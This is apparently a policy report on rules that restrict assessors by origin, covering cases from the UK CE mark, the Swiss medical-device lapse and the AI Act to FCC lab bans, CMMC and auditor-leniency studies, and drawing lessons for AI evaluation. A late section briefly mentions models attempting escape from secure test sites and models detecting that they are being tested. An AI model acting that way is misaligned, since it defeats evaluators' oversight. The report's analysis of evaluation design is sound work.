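The policy covers 18 sets of regulations, for products from toys to pressure vessels, according to the US International Trade Administration's *United Kingdom Extends CE Mark Recognition*. Medical devices and construction products fall under other departments and have followed their own timetables.

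The government justified its retreat by citing the burden on business. Cedrec's *CE mark to be used indefinitely in the UK* (2023) attributes the earlier delays to economic pressures, COVID and the war in Ukraine, which had left companies unprepared. Manufacturers had lobbied for years against what they saw as red tape, according to the National Law Review's *Goodbye to UKCA Mark*. Nobody in government argued that British and European assessors differed in competence.

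Some sectors had too few British assessors. Britain had only four approved bodies for medical devices until 2023, when the regulator designated three more. Two of the three, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, were British arms of German groups. As in the EU, requiring assessors to be established locally brought in foreign expertise through subsidiaries, but in Britain this took more than two years after Brexit.

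The repeated delays also meant that companies that had spent money on the new UKCA mark got little for it, as the National Law Review points out. Zoe Betts, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, predicted that companies selling across Europe would choose the CE mark and that the last delay could be the "death knell" for the UKCA mark. If she was right, a British approved body that had hired assessors because it expected compulsory work would have had too little for them to do. A domestic industry is unlikely to grow under an origin rule that its customers expect the government to drop.

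Britain's experience is better evidence about the cost and politics of origin rules than about their effect on quality. Most manufacturers could keep using European bodies, so there is no clear before and after to compare, and the accounts of the policy include no figures for accidents or recalls. Britain ended up recognising European assessors while the EU still refused to recognise British ones. It could do this because the two sets of rules were so similar. A government that accepted foreign AI evaluations would have less reason to trust them, since evaluators don't yet share a common standard.

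### Switzerland's overnight exclusion

Under a mutual recognition agreement, Switzerland and the EU accepted assessments by each other's bodies. When the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, Switzerland changed its own law to match, as the Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation* describes. The two sides also had to update the agreement, but the Commission would not do that without progress on a broader treaty on Swiss-EU relations.

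On 26 May 2021, the Swiss government withdrew from the treaty talks. The same day, the new regulation took effect and the European Commission confirmed that recognition for medical devices had ended, according to Casus Consulting's *Swexit update Switzerland is a third country for medical devices*. In its notice to the industry, the Commission said that existing certificates from Swiss bodies were no longer valid and that manufacturers needed new ones from a body in the EU.

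The Swiss Association for Quality and Management Systems (SQS) was the only Swiss notified body left for medical devices. Swissinfo's *Swiss medical device exports to the EU will become more difficult* reports that SQS had warned of trouble beforehand and said it had already built the new requirements into its certification process. Mondaq's *Trends and Developments* reports that SQS lost a significant part of its business. The manufacturers it had certified were worse off, because they could no longer sell those devices in the EU until another body certified them.

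Manufacturers with SQS certificates had almost no time to prepare. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, had reported that the Commission was proposing the same grace period for existing SQS certificates as for European ones, but according to the Swiss law firm Streichenberg, SQS certificates lost recognition immediately. *MRA & CH*, by the German industry group Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik, publicised a legal opinion that disputed whether the EU could do this. By comparison, when an EU body loses its designation, the Medical Device Regulation lets its certificates run for another nine months if the national authority sees no safety problem and another body takes over responsibility. Manufacturers could therefore get more time after a European assessor failed an inspection than after SQS lost recognition in a diplomatic dispute unrelated to its work.

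The affected companies also had to look for a new notified body when only about 20 had been designated under the new regulation, so the origin rule and the general shortage made each other worse. A manufacturer that might have found a new body within a few months in 2018 had to compete with thousands of others in 2021.

Of these cases, Switzerland's most clearly separates origin from competence, because SQS had the same staff and methods on 27 May as on 25 May. The comparison is imperfect, though, because SQS would have needed a new designation to issue certificates under the stricter regulation and might not have got one. SQS was also the only Swiss body involved, so Europe lost little of its capacity, although the loss was large for the companies that depended on it.

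None of the accounts of the Swiss lapse gives any figure for safety, so they don't show how exclusion affected quality. A comparison of fault rates could. Suppose SQS had certified 200 devices and other bodies then reassessed them all. If they found serious faults in 20 of the devices, but in only 4 of every 200 that came to them from European bodies, SQS had probably been too lenient and patients gained from its exclusion. If the rates were about equal, the exclusion added expense and delay without making devices safer.

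The evidence of harm to supervision is better. Swiss authorities have no access to EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, and no longer take part in the working groups on joint surveillance, according to *EU-Switzerland*, a news report for the pharmaceutical industry. Regulators use such channels to learn that a device has failed elsewhere. Switzerland went on using many of the same devices with less information about them, and the EU lost the help of Swiss inspectors. If countries stopped recognising each other's AI evaluators, they might also lose reports of incidents and dangerous behaviour, which could matter more than the evaluations.

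Switzerland continued to accept devices with EU certificates after the lapse. As a small country that imports much of its medical equipment, it had little choice. The regulator Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021) sets out the emergency rules, which the government approved a week before the lapse. In November 2022 the Swiss parliament told the government to accept devices approved under non-European systems too, such as that of the US Food and Drug Administration. Having lost access to one group of assessors, Switzerland looked for more foreign ones instead of trying to build a complete set at home. A package of agreements negotiated with the EU in 2024 is meant to restore mutual recognition.

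### The first assessors under the AI Act

The AI Act's system for notified bodies started late. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and a testing firm cannot apply to become a notified body where there is no authority. A week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced theirs, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national arrangements. In France, ministries and agencies reportedly could not agree on how to divide responsibilities, and in Germany an early election delayed the process.

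Two firms announced in March 2026 that they had accreditation to assess biometric AI. DEKRA (2026), a German testing group, called itself the first. Two weeks later BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council. Accreditation comes before notification, and neither firm said in its announcement that a government had notified it. It is unclear how many bodies have completed the process since. The Commission's public list gives the official number, but that number will overstate capacity for a while if AI follows the pattern of medical devices, where a quarter of designated bodies had yet to finish a demanding case.

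BSI's presence shows that the establishment rule does little to restrict a large foreign group, since BSI already had a Dutch subsidiary for reasons unrelated to AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have no such office.

So far the AI Act resembles the medical-device bottleneck more than the British or Swiss case. The Act creates a new kind of designation, few firms have it, and the authorities were slow to set up. The EU has again responded by allowing more time, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU has also let bodies from older product regimes assess AI temporarily without a new designation. Excluding foreign bodies did not cause the shortage, and removing the establishment rule today would probably not end it.

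The two bottlenecks will soon overlap. Notified bodies for medical devices are supposed to assess the AI in those devices as part of the same procedure. Their association, Team-NB, listed the availability of designating authorities among the conditions for success in its *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In October 2025 it warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025). After the July 2026 amendments were agreed in outline, Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence* added that its members might still need a completely new designation for AI. Team-NB represents the firms that would need this designation, so it has an interest in lighter procedures, but the survey figures support its concern about time. Certificates take 13 to 24 months, so a manufacturer that needs one by mid-2028 should sign a contract between mid-2026 and spring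 2027.

Demand for notified bodies may be lower for AI than for medical devices, since many high-risk AI systems do not need one. Lower demand would shorten waiting times but would not improve assessors' knowledge of AI. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that procedures from older product laws are suited to risks specific to AI, and those are the procedures most notified bodies know. A firm could satisfy the establishment rule, hold a valid designation for machinery or medical devices and still have little experience of how machine-learning systems fail.

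## Duplicated testing and local-laboratory rules in cybersecurity

Governments restricted who may test network equipment and audit suppliers' cybersecurity well before they regulated AI. The United States bars laboratories under Chinese control, while India and China want testing done domestically. Either policy can make a manufacturer pay for the same test twice. The value of the second test depends on how often it catches problems the first one missed.

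### The cost of separate systems

Suppose J countries each want the same n products tested. A laboratory costs F to set up, and each test costs v. If every country insists on its own laboratory and tests, they spend J(F + nv) in total. If they all recognise one laboratory's results, they spend F + nv. With three countries, a $2 million laboratory and 20 tests at $50,000 each, separate systems cost $9 million and a shared one costs $3 million.

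Small countries lose most from separate testing because they have fewer tests to spread the laboratory's cost across. In this example, each test costs $150,000, including its share of the laboratory's cost, but a country that tests only 4 products pays $550,000 for each.

The countries could also each keep a laboratory but divide the tests between them and accept each other's results. That costs JF + nv, or $7 million. They keep the ability to test at home, which governments often want, but save only $2 million of the possible $6 million.

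The formula overstates the savings if a single laboratory can't handle everyone's products, or if each country buys different products and so has little to share.

### When a second test finds more

Suppose one well-funded test misses 20% of serious problems. If two countries split the same budget, each can afford only a weaker test, which misses 40%. If the two tests' errors are independent, both miss a given problem 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they miss fewer serious problems than the single well-funded test.

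But testers with similar training and methods tend to miss the same things. A correlation of ρ between their errors adds ρ × 0.4 × 0.6 to the chance that both miss. At a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 16% + 12% = 28%, which is higher than the single test's chance of a miss. The two arrangements are equally likely to miss at a correlation of about 0.17, so splitting the budget helps only if the testers work quite differently.

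This assumes the developer repairs a fault everywhere once either tester has found it. If one country keeps its findings secret and the developer fixes only the version sold there, users in the other country depend on their own country's test and face the full 40%.

| Arrangement | Problems missed if errors are independent | Problems missed at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One well-funded test | 20% | 20% |
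| Two tests on half the budget each, findings shared | 16% | 28% |
| Two tests on half the budget each, findings not shared | 40% in each country | 40% in each country |
| Two well-funded tests at twice the cost, findings shared | 4% | 12% |

Requiring a product to pass two tests also makes sound products more likely to fail. If each test wrongly fails 10% of sound products, the two together fail 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

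How strongly two testers' errors correlate depends on the kind of test. Two competent laboratories measuring a phone's radio power against a legal limit should get nearly the same answer, so repeating the measurement mostly guards against fraud and carelessness. But two teams looking for unknown security flaws may find quite different ones. Evaluating a frontier model is usually more like looking for security flaws than measuring radio power.

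### The US bar on laboratories under Chinese control

Most devices that transmit radio signals, such as phones and routers, need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. An accredited laboratory tests the device, and a separate certification body reviews the results and issues the certificate. Certification bodies have to be in the United States or a country that has a mutual recognition agreement with it. This requirement did not apply to laboratories, and most testing now takes place near the factories in China.

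The FCC's ownership rule, adopted in May 2025, covers both certification bodies and laboratories and treats a 10% stake as control. The barred owners include foreign adversary governments and companies on several US security lists. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) reports that 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to get it by the end of April 2026. Several belonged to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Two others appear from their names to be joint ventures of the Western testing groups UL and TÜV Rheinland with CCIC, a state-owned Chinese inspection company. Because the rule is based on ownership, the Western partners' expertise made no difference.

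The FCC gave two main reasons. Laboratories see new products before they go on sale, so a hostile government could use the laboratories to steal designs. American officials also have trouble enforcing their rules against companies in countries such as China, and some of these companies have avoided penalties by using the international procedure for serving legal papers.

The FCC went further on 30 April 2026, when it created a faster review for new kinds of technology tested in the United States or in a country that grants American laboratories equal treatment. It also proposed to stop recognising laboratories in all other countries, whoever owns them. The FCC only invited comments on this proposal, although TechRadar's *Federal regulator to ban all Chinese labs from vetting US-bound devices* described the vote as a ban. The technology site Devtake estimates that the proposal would affect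 126 laboratories in China and Hong Kong, and Gadget Review's *FCC Bans All Chinese Testing Labs From US Electronics Certification* says that 27 of the affected laboratories are subsidiaries of Western groups. Neither figure comes from the FCC's order.

In 2024, American laboratories tested 3.6% of newly authorised devices, and laboratories in countries with recognition agreements tested 12.5%. TechRadar puts China's share at 75%. Under the proposal, the laboratories that now do 16% of the testing would have to do about six times as much if the number of devices stayed the same, though countries with newer trade agreements could take on some of the work. The FCC concedes that its removals have already "reduced the supply of testing".

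The order doesn't claim that the 23 laboratories made more mistakes than others. It cites the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which withdrew accreditation from some Chinese laboratories in January 2026 on the grounds that it could not rely on their paperwork without independent oversight in China. This is a serious argument about supervision, but it doesn't include a measured error rate. Some testing companies wanted the FCC to audit laboratories and retest products more often instead of excluding whole countries.

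The faster review could even reduce quality a little, because FCC staff will spend less time on results from favoured countries and fewer types of equipment tested there will need the extra review. A laboratory in Ohio will therefore get less scrutiny than one in Shenzhen, even if the Ohio laboratory is less careful.

Better evidence may come from retests of products already on sale. Certification bodies must retest a sample of the devices they have approved, and the FCC has told its staff to make significant failures public. If devices originally tested by excluded laboratories failed more often than similar devices tested by American ones, the exclusion would have improved testing quality as well as security.

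### Local testing in India and China

India has been trying for more than a decade to have telecoms security testing done domestically. A Department of Telecommunications letter to operators quotes a licence condition that let them rely on certificates from foreign laboratories until 31 March 2013. From 1 April 2013, the condition required testing by authorised laboratories in India. The department postponed this requirement to April 2017 and then postponed it again.

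A newer scheme has followed the same pattern. The department's security arm, the National Centre for Communication Security, writes security requirements and designates laboratories to test against them. Certification of optical broadband equipment was due to become compulsory in April 2025, but the government postponed this to the end of August and then to the end of December (Outlook Business' *DoT Extends Deadline for Mandatory Testing of Broadband Gears Until Dec 31*). At the start of 2026, India had nine designated security laboratories that together covered 27 types of equipment and network functions (Bureaucrats India's *Telecom security rules reset for 2026 with longer certifications*).

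To fill the gap, India gives manufacturers temporary certificates while laboratories are still testing their equipment, in return for a promise to fix whatever the tests find, as *Communications minister announces major strategic reforms to strengthen India's telecom security ecosystem* explains. The Department of Telecommunications (2025) extended this arrangement for two years from January 2026 and presented the reform package as part of the government's policy of economic self-reliance. Equipment can therefore enter Indian networks before testing is finished. Critics quoted in the European Commission's *Extension of Pro Tem Certification Scheme could boost India's telecom MSME sector* (2026) worry that this weakens the scheme's security purpose.

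Some delays may have causes other than a shortage of laboratories. TelecomTalk relayed a report that foreign manufacturers were reluctant to submit their equipment, but the security centre denied this. The available accounts don't include the number of faults Indian laboratories have found, so they can't be used to judge whether local testing is better than the foreign certification it was meant to replace.

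India's rules also duplicated tests domestically. Small differences in how a manufacturer compiled its software gave each version of a broadband terminal a different digital fingerprint, so each version needed its own certificate. The government has now put these variants under a single procedure. Requiring a separate certificate for each version of an AI model would be expensive, because developers update their models far more often than manufacturers change a terminal.

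India still accepts some foreign test reports for another telecoms certification scheme. CAICT's *India* describes an extension of this acceptance to 30 June 2026 for four product types, including mobile base stations, but only for reports from countries that don't share a border with India. This condition excludes Chinese laboratories without naming China. It also excludes any laboratory in Nepal or Bangladesh, however good, while allowing accredited ones from the rest of the world.

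China's local-testing rule is older. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, companies may not sell certain network equipment and security products, such as routers and firewalls, until a qualified institution has certified or tested them. The Chinese authorities designate these institutions, so a German laboratory's report on the same router doesn't replace the Chinese test. The law's stated purpose is network security, but it also requires officials to promote mutual acceptance of results and avoid repeated tests. In practice, this has mainly reduced overlap between Chinese agencies. In July 2023, for example, the Ministry of Public Security stopped issuing its separate sales licences for security products. As in India, there is little public evidence of how many faults the tests catch.

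Together, the Chinese and American rules cause the duplication described by the cost formula. A manufacturer could once use a Chinese state laboratory with FCC recognition for both markets and share the equipment, staff and preparation. Now the United States doesn't accept that laboratory's reports, and China doesn't accept reports from American laboratories. The cost won't always double, because the two countries test for partly different things. But where the measurements are the same, the manufacturer pays for them twice and learns little from the second set.

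### The queue for American defence contractors

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) imposed origin conditions and required far more assessments than the market could supply. The programme checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Their contracts already required this, but the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that they didn't protect it consistently. CMMC would have made many of them hire an authorised assessment firm every three years to check 110 security requirements.

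*CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), sets the conditions for these firms. A firm must disclose foreign ownership, control or influence, and the Pentagon can disqualify it on those grounds. Its assessors need a background investigation that finds them eligible for national security work. Staff who can't get one must meet an equivalent standard set by the Pentagon. So the rule does not explicitly bar foreign citizens, but they depend on the Pentagon to accept another check.

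Other conditions do not concern origin. The firm must pass a security assessment by a government team. Each assessment it conducts needs at least two certified assessors, plus a third to check the quality of their work. A lead assessor must have at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

By December 2025, 92 firms were authorised to carry out assessments and another 28 were in the process of authorisation, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The firms could draw on 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead. The Pentagon estimated that 118,289 companies and other bodies would need outside certification by the end of the three-year rollout (Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Rule May Help Fend Off FCA Claims* (2025)). Spread evenly, that is about 39,000 assessments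 a year, or 136 for each lead assessor, who would have to finish each one in less than two working days. If a lead assessor could manage 20 a year, the programme would need nearly 2,000 of them.

The Pentagon suspended the requirement on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed a shortage of assessors and the cost to small businesses (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). GAO had reported in March that the Pentagon had not assessed the risk of having too few assessors. Officials considered that risk outside their control and planned to rely on waivers.

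Managers at Redspin, one of the authorised firms, disagreed that the queue was so bad. They told ExecutiveGov in May that booking six to ten months ahead was normal for a programme of this size. Redspin sells these assessments, so it has an interest in keeping the programme.

The origin conditions probably caused only a small part of the shortage. Even if they had kept out 46 firms, half as many as the programme authorised, admitting those firms would have cut the load only from about 430 assessments a year per firm to about 290, which is still far too many. *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled* (Camejo, 2026) gives other causes: large contractors demanded certificates from suppliers that didn't need them, companies misunderstood which information the rules covered, and many put off the work for years and then tried to book at once. Camejo works for a consultancy that helps contractors comply, and so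 has close experience of the problem but is not a neutral observer.

The rule was meant to replace self-assessment with something better, but the suspension left contractors to assess themselves for the time being, apart from some government-led checks. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that many contractors doubt their own results, even though reported scores have reached a record high. They have reason to, since a government team gave one contractor −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, and in June 2026 the company paid about $507,000 to settle claims that it hadn't met the requirements.

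CMMC also shows that a government can check assessors' loyalties and still neglect their competence. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined 11 authorised firms and found that the Cyber AB, the programme's private accreditation body, had authorised four of them without evidence that the person in charge of quality control held the required certificate. The lapse doesn't prove that the four firms' assessments were poor, but the certificate is a basic check of competence.

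The programme's future was still undecided in the autumn. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a Pentagon consultation supported the pause, while the Cyber AB defended the use of private assessors and asked for less duplicated paperwork. In late October the Pentagon's task force outlined some short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

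The comparison with AI is limited in two ways. An AI regime would never face a queue of 100,000 companies, because there are at most a few dozen frontier developers. But CMMC assessors are easier to train than frontier evaluators, because they work from a fixed list, as notified bodies mostly do. Even that list was out of date, since the Pentagon still used the 2020 version of the underlying standard after a new one came out in 2024. The bodies that train assessors said they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams. AI test methods would go out of date much faster than the CMMC standard did.

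### European rules on cloud providers and on assessors

The EU's dispute over cloud "sovereignty" concerns restrictions on service providers rather than on their assessors. It arose over EUCS, a planned European cybersecurity certificate for cloud services. France and some other governments wanted the highest level to require providers to have EU headquarters and protection from foreign laws. American providers and several other member states objected, and a March 2024 draft dropped those requirements. The scheme had not been adopted when the Commission proposed new cybersecurity legislation in January 2026.

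The criteria would have kept Amazon or Microsoft from getting the top certificate for cloud services they controlled, but would not have stopped an American-owned firm in Europe from auditing a French cloud provider. They could still have affected AI evaluators indirectly, because evaluators rent a lot of computing power. If a government required a "sovereign" cloud for sensitive tests, an evaluator might have to move its tools there, and the developer would have to trust one more company with its model.

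The January proposal, known as the Cybersecurity Act 2, does deal with assessors. The Commission could designate a country that poses serious and structural risks, and entities it controls, as high-risk suppliers. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that these suppliers could not take part in EU cybersecurity certification or conformity assessment. They would also lose access to European standards work and some public contracts. The rule resembles the FCC's more than India's, since it would exclude selected foreigners instead of requiring everyone to test in Europe.

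One possible ground for designation is a law that requires companies to report software flaws early to their own government. Such a law affects assessors because their job is to find flaws. Even an honest and skilled laboratory subject to it might have to tell a foreign intelligence service about a weakness before the manufacturer had fixed it. An AI evaluator that discovered how to bypass a model's safeguards could be in the same position.

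The Cybersecurity Act 2 is a proposal that still needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so it provides no evidence yet. The European Parliament's summary, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, says the law would allow international recognition of European certificates where the European and foreign systems are equivalent. The EU could therefore become stricter towards some countries and more open towards others under the same law.

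### Which AI testing facilities to share

A manufacturer can send a router to a laboratory in another country at little cost. The equivalent for an AI model is sending its weights, which are what the developer and its government most want to protect. If each site holding the weights has a 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of three sites is about 3%. The FCC's concern about early access to new products therefore applies even more strongly to AI. It is a reason to vet evaluators carefully, but also a reason not to require a test laboratory in every country.

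Secure computing is probably the most wasteful thing to duplicate. A site that can run a frontier model safely needs expensive chips, strong physical and digital protection, and staff to monitor the model for escape attempts. Two sites with the same equipment won't find more problems than one with enough capacity. Evaluators from several countries could take turns using one site or connect to it remotely under supervision. Governments might still want a second site in case the first fails or its host country cuts them off, as the United States briefly did to foreign users in June 2026.

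Separate private test sets, however, can catch more than a shared one. If two countries use the same questions, the errors in their evaluations will be highly correlated, and the second evaluation will add little. Questions written by different experts can reveal different weaknesses, as the American and British institutes' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024. Separate sets also limit the damage if one leaks into a model's training data. Finding enough experts to write them is difficult, especially in biology.

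Most biological evaluations consist of written questions and need no laboratory. The few uplift studies in which people carry out harmless procedures do need equipment, safety approval and trained supervisors, but they are rare enough that one good laboratory could serve several countries. Repeating a study elsewhere with different participants would be useful mainly when the first result was surprising or borderline.

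Suppose, using invented figures, that three countries each need $6 million of secure computing, a $3 million biology laboratory and a $1 million private test set, and that each spends another $4 million running its tests. If they duplicate everything, they spend $42 million. If they share the computing and the laboratory but write and run their own tests, they spend $24 million. A single evaluation for all three would cost $14 million, but it would miss any problem its one test set didn't cover. The shared arrangement costs $10 million more and adds two test sets, each written and run by a different country.

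Sharing facilities also makes the teams' errors somewhat correlated. If the site has a bug that makes the model perform badly, or if the model can detect from its surroundings that it is in a test, all three teams may reach the same wrong conclusion. They could reduce this risk by each adapting the software that runs the model and occasionally repeating an important test elsewhere.

A government won't share classified tests even with its allies, but it could share the results, or at least warn them that a model had failed. Without such warnings, each country pays for its own tests and remains exposed to faults that only other countries have found.

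## Whether domestic assessors certify more leniently

Besides adding cost, an origin rule may change how strict assessors choose to be, in either direction. A protected domestic assessor might be lenient with domestic developers because it has few competitors, depends on the same politicians as they do, or wants a national company to succeed. But the rule might also make assessors stricter, because a developer could no longer threaten to switch to a more lenient assessor abroad.

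A simple calculation shows how either could happen. An assessor that has found a serious fault gains financially from passing the system anyway if

aV > qS

Here, a is how much a failing verdict raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the value of that client's future fees. q is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and S is the loss the assessor would suffer if exposed.

Suppose the fees are worth $4 million and exposure would cost the assessor $5 million. In an open market with 20 assessors, the chance of losing the developer by being strict (a) might be 50%, and the chance that leniency is exposed (q) might be 20%. Leniency then protects an expected $2 million in fees at an expected cost of $1 million, so it is profitable. If an origin rule leaves only two assessors, the developer has fewer alternatives and a might fall to 10%. Leniency then protects only $0.4 million,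 and the assessor does better to be strict. But if the government also wants to shield the developer and checks less often, q might fall to 5%. The expected cost then drops to $0.25 million, and leniency is profitable again.

Frontier AI has so few developers that V could be very large, in which case even a small chance of losing a client would matter. The formula also leaves out the possibility that an assessor sincerely judges a familiar company more leniently than an unfamiliar one.

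### Favour towards the home side

Listed companies in China can hire an auditor that works mainly in their own province or one from elsewhere, which allows a comparison between local and outside assessors under the same national law. An auditor with reservations about a company's accounts issues a "qualified" opinion instead of a clean one. Between 1996 and 2002, local auditors tended to report more favourably than outside auditors on companies owned by the local government.

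Local auditors specifically favoured companies that the local government owned, more likely because of political influence and the auditors' dependence on local business than because they knew local businesses better. Better knowledge should have helped them with all their local clients.

Companies with a qualified opinion were also more likely than others to replace an outside auditor with a local one, and those owned by the local government could get a better opinion by switching. When a local-government company kept its auditor after a qualified opinion, a local auditor was still 8% more likely than an outside one to give it a clean opinion the next time. A rule requiring local auditors would have removed the stricter outside auditors.

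Chan, Lin and Wong (2010) found local favour in regions where legal and market institutions were weak. Local auditors there were also more likely to give clean opinions than those in regions with stronger institutions. In terms of the formula, closeness to the client probably does the most harm where the risk of exposure is low.

These figures compare opinions with one another, not with the true state of the accounts, so some of the extra clean opinions may have been correct. The companies also chose their own auditors, and one with something to hide may have looked for a local auditor. The comparison with AI works best for a country whose government owns or promotes a developer and also has power over the assessors, and less well where the government has no stake in the developer and the courts are independent.

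Evidence of home bias across national borders comes from sovereign ratings, which are judgements of how likely a government is to repay its debts. Fuchs and Gehring, in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, compared the ratings that nine agencies from six countries gave to 143 governments and territories between 1990 and 2013. They estimated that, on average, an agency rated its home country almost one step higher on a 21-step scale than the country's economy and politics would justify.

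Much of this bias seems to be cultural. Agencies also gave higher ratings to countries whose languages resembled their home country's, and to countries where their home country's banks had a lot of money at risk. Analysts seem to have been more optimistic about the risks in culturally similar countries, as Fuchs and Gehring found no sign that agencies knew more about them. They also found no robust sign that geopolitical alliances mattered.

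Agencies rate some governments that have not hired them, so the wish to keep a client is probably not the whole explanation. But a government can also put pressure on a domestic agency in other ways. Two weeks after the small American agency Egan-Jones downgraded the United States in 2012, the US financial regulator brought a case against it over an old application for official recognition. The timing does not prove that the downgrade prompted the case, but it shows how exposed a domestic assessor is to its own government.

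If AI systems were spread evenly over a 21-step scale and had to reach a certain step to pass, one step of favour would change the verdict on about 5% of them, all close to the pass mark. The bias could be smaller for an automated test with a right answer, and larger where the assessor has to judge whether a company's safety culture is sound. Country ratings also differ from certification because a country can't quickly fix a fault and ask to be assessed again, as an AI developer might.

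### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The best evidence on the effects of who chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly pollution audit. Under the usual system, each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years in a sample of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

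About half of the factories were picked at random for the new system. A lottery decided which auditor each of these factories had to use, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

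Near the end, the colleges repeated measurements at some factories under the usual system. Auditors had reported only 7% of these factories as breaking the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements put 59% above it. Auditors had also placed 73% just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, while the repeat measurements put only 19% there. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

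Gujarat is one of the few places where researchers have measured almost directly how often assessors miss problems. Across all pollutants, about 44% of readings at factories under the usual system were above the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant. Assuming they made few errors in the other direction, they missed roughly two violations in three. Under the new system they missed about one in seven. Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories normally differ), and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop.

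Differences between audit firms can't explain this result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution when the factory had not chosen them. The Gujarat regulator had certified all of them, so they had the same standing as local assessors in both groups. The usual system already had seemingly strong safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certification.

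The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because there were too few factories to test the lottery, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat measurements separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but all the auditors in the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might still take a bribe if nobody repeated its measurements, and repeat measurements would be less effective if factories could still reward auditors known for leniency.

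A regulator could copy much of this for AI by paying assessors from a levy on developers and repeating a sample of their tests on the same version of the model. Repeating tests would work better for automated tests than for open-ended attacks on a model. Assigning assessors by lottery also requires several competent ones, and a strict origin rule might not leave enough.

Car emission tests in New York State show that competition can make assessors slightly more lenient even when they can't compete on price. Private garages there test cars for a fixed fee and hope to keep the owners as repair customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate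 by less than 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%, or about one more pass for every 100 cars that should fail.

The effect is small, but its pattern suggests leniency. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when they had rivals nearby. Rivals also made little difference for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New stations, which had to win customers, responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones.

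A government that tries to build a domestic industry of AI assessors quickly should consider how the new emissions-testing stations behaved. New firms have the fewest clients and the greatest need to please them, and an AI evaluation leaves far more to the assessor's discretion than a plug-in emissions test does.

The effect in New York may be small because most drivers there already had many stations to choose from. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies serve each local market and about half of the markets have only one. When the government let in another company, pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points for the whole inspection. For the emissions part alone, they rose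 from about 90% to 95%, so the stations rejected half as many polluting cars.

The rise was largest where one company had previously had a monopoly, and further competitors added little. Air pollution also rose by about 20% in places that gained a competitor, so the existing stations had probably not just been too strict. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, and found almost no effect there either.

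The Chilean result contradicts the idea that a shortage of competitors makes assessors lenient. A company with no rivals could fail a car without losing business because the owner had nowhere else to go. The result also means that an origin rule might do little to stop assessor shopping unless it left only one assessor, since a developer that can choose between two domestic firms can still pressure each by threatening to hire the other. But a single assessor would have drawbacks too, including the lack of a second opinion.

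A Chilean inspection company also had thousands of small customers and a government concession it could lose, whereas a monopoly AI assessor might have three customers, each with more money and political influence than the assessor. As an alternative to a monopoly, Barahona and colleagues suggest keeping several assessors, assigning each customer to one, and charging customers who want to switch. This would suit AI at least as well.

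### Shopping for a notified body

A medical device manufacturer in the EU can choose a notified body in any member state that covers its product type. The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system, but PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

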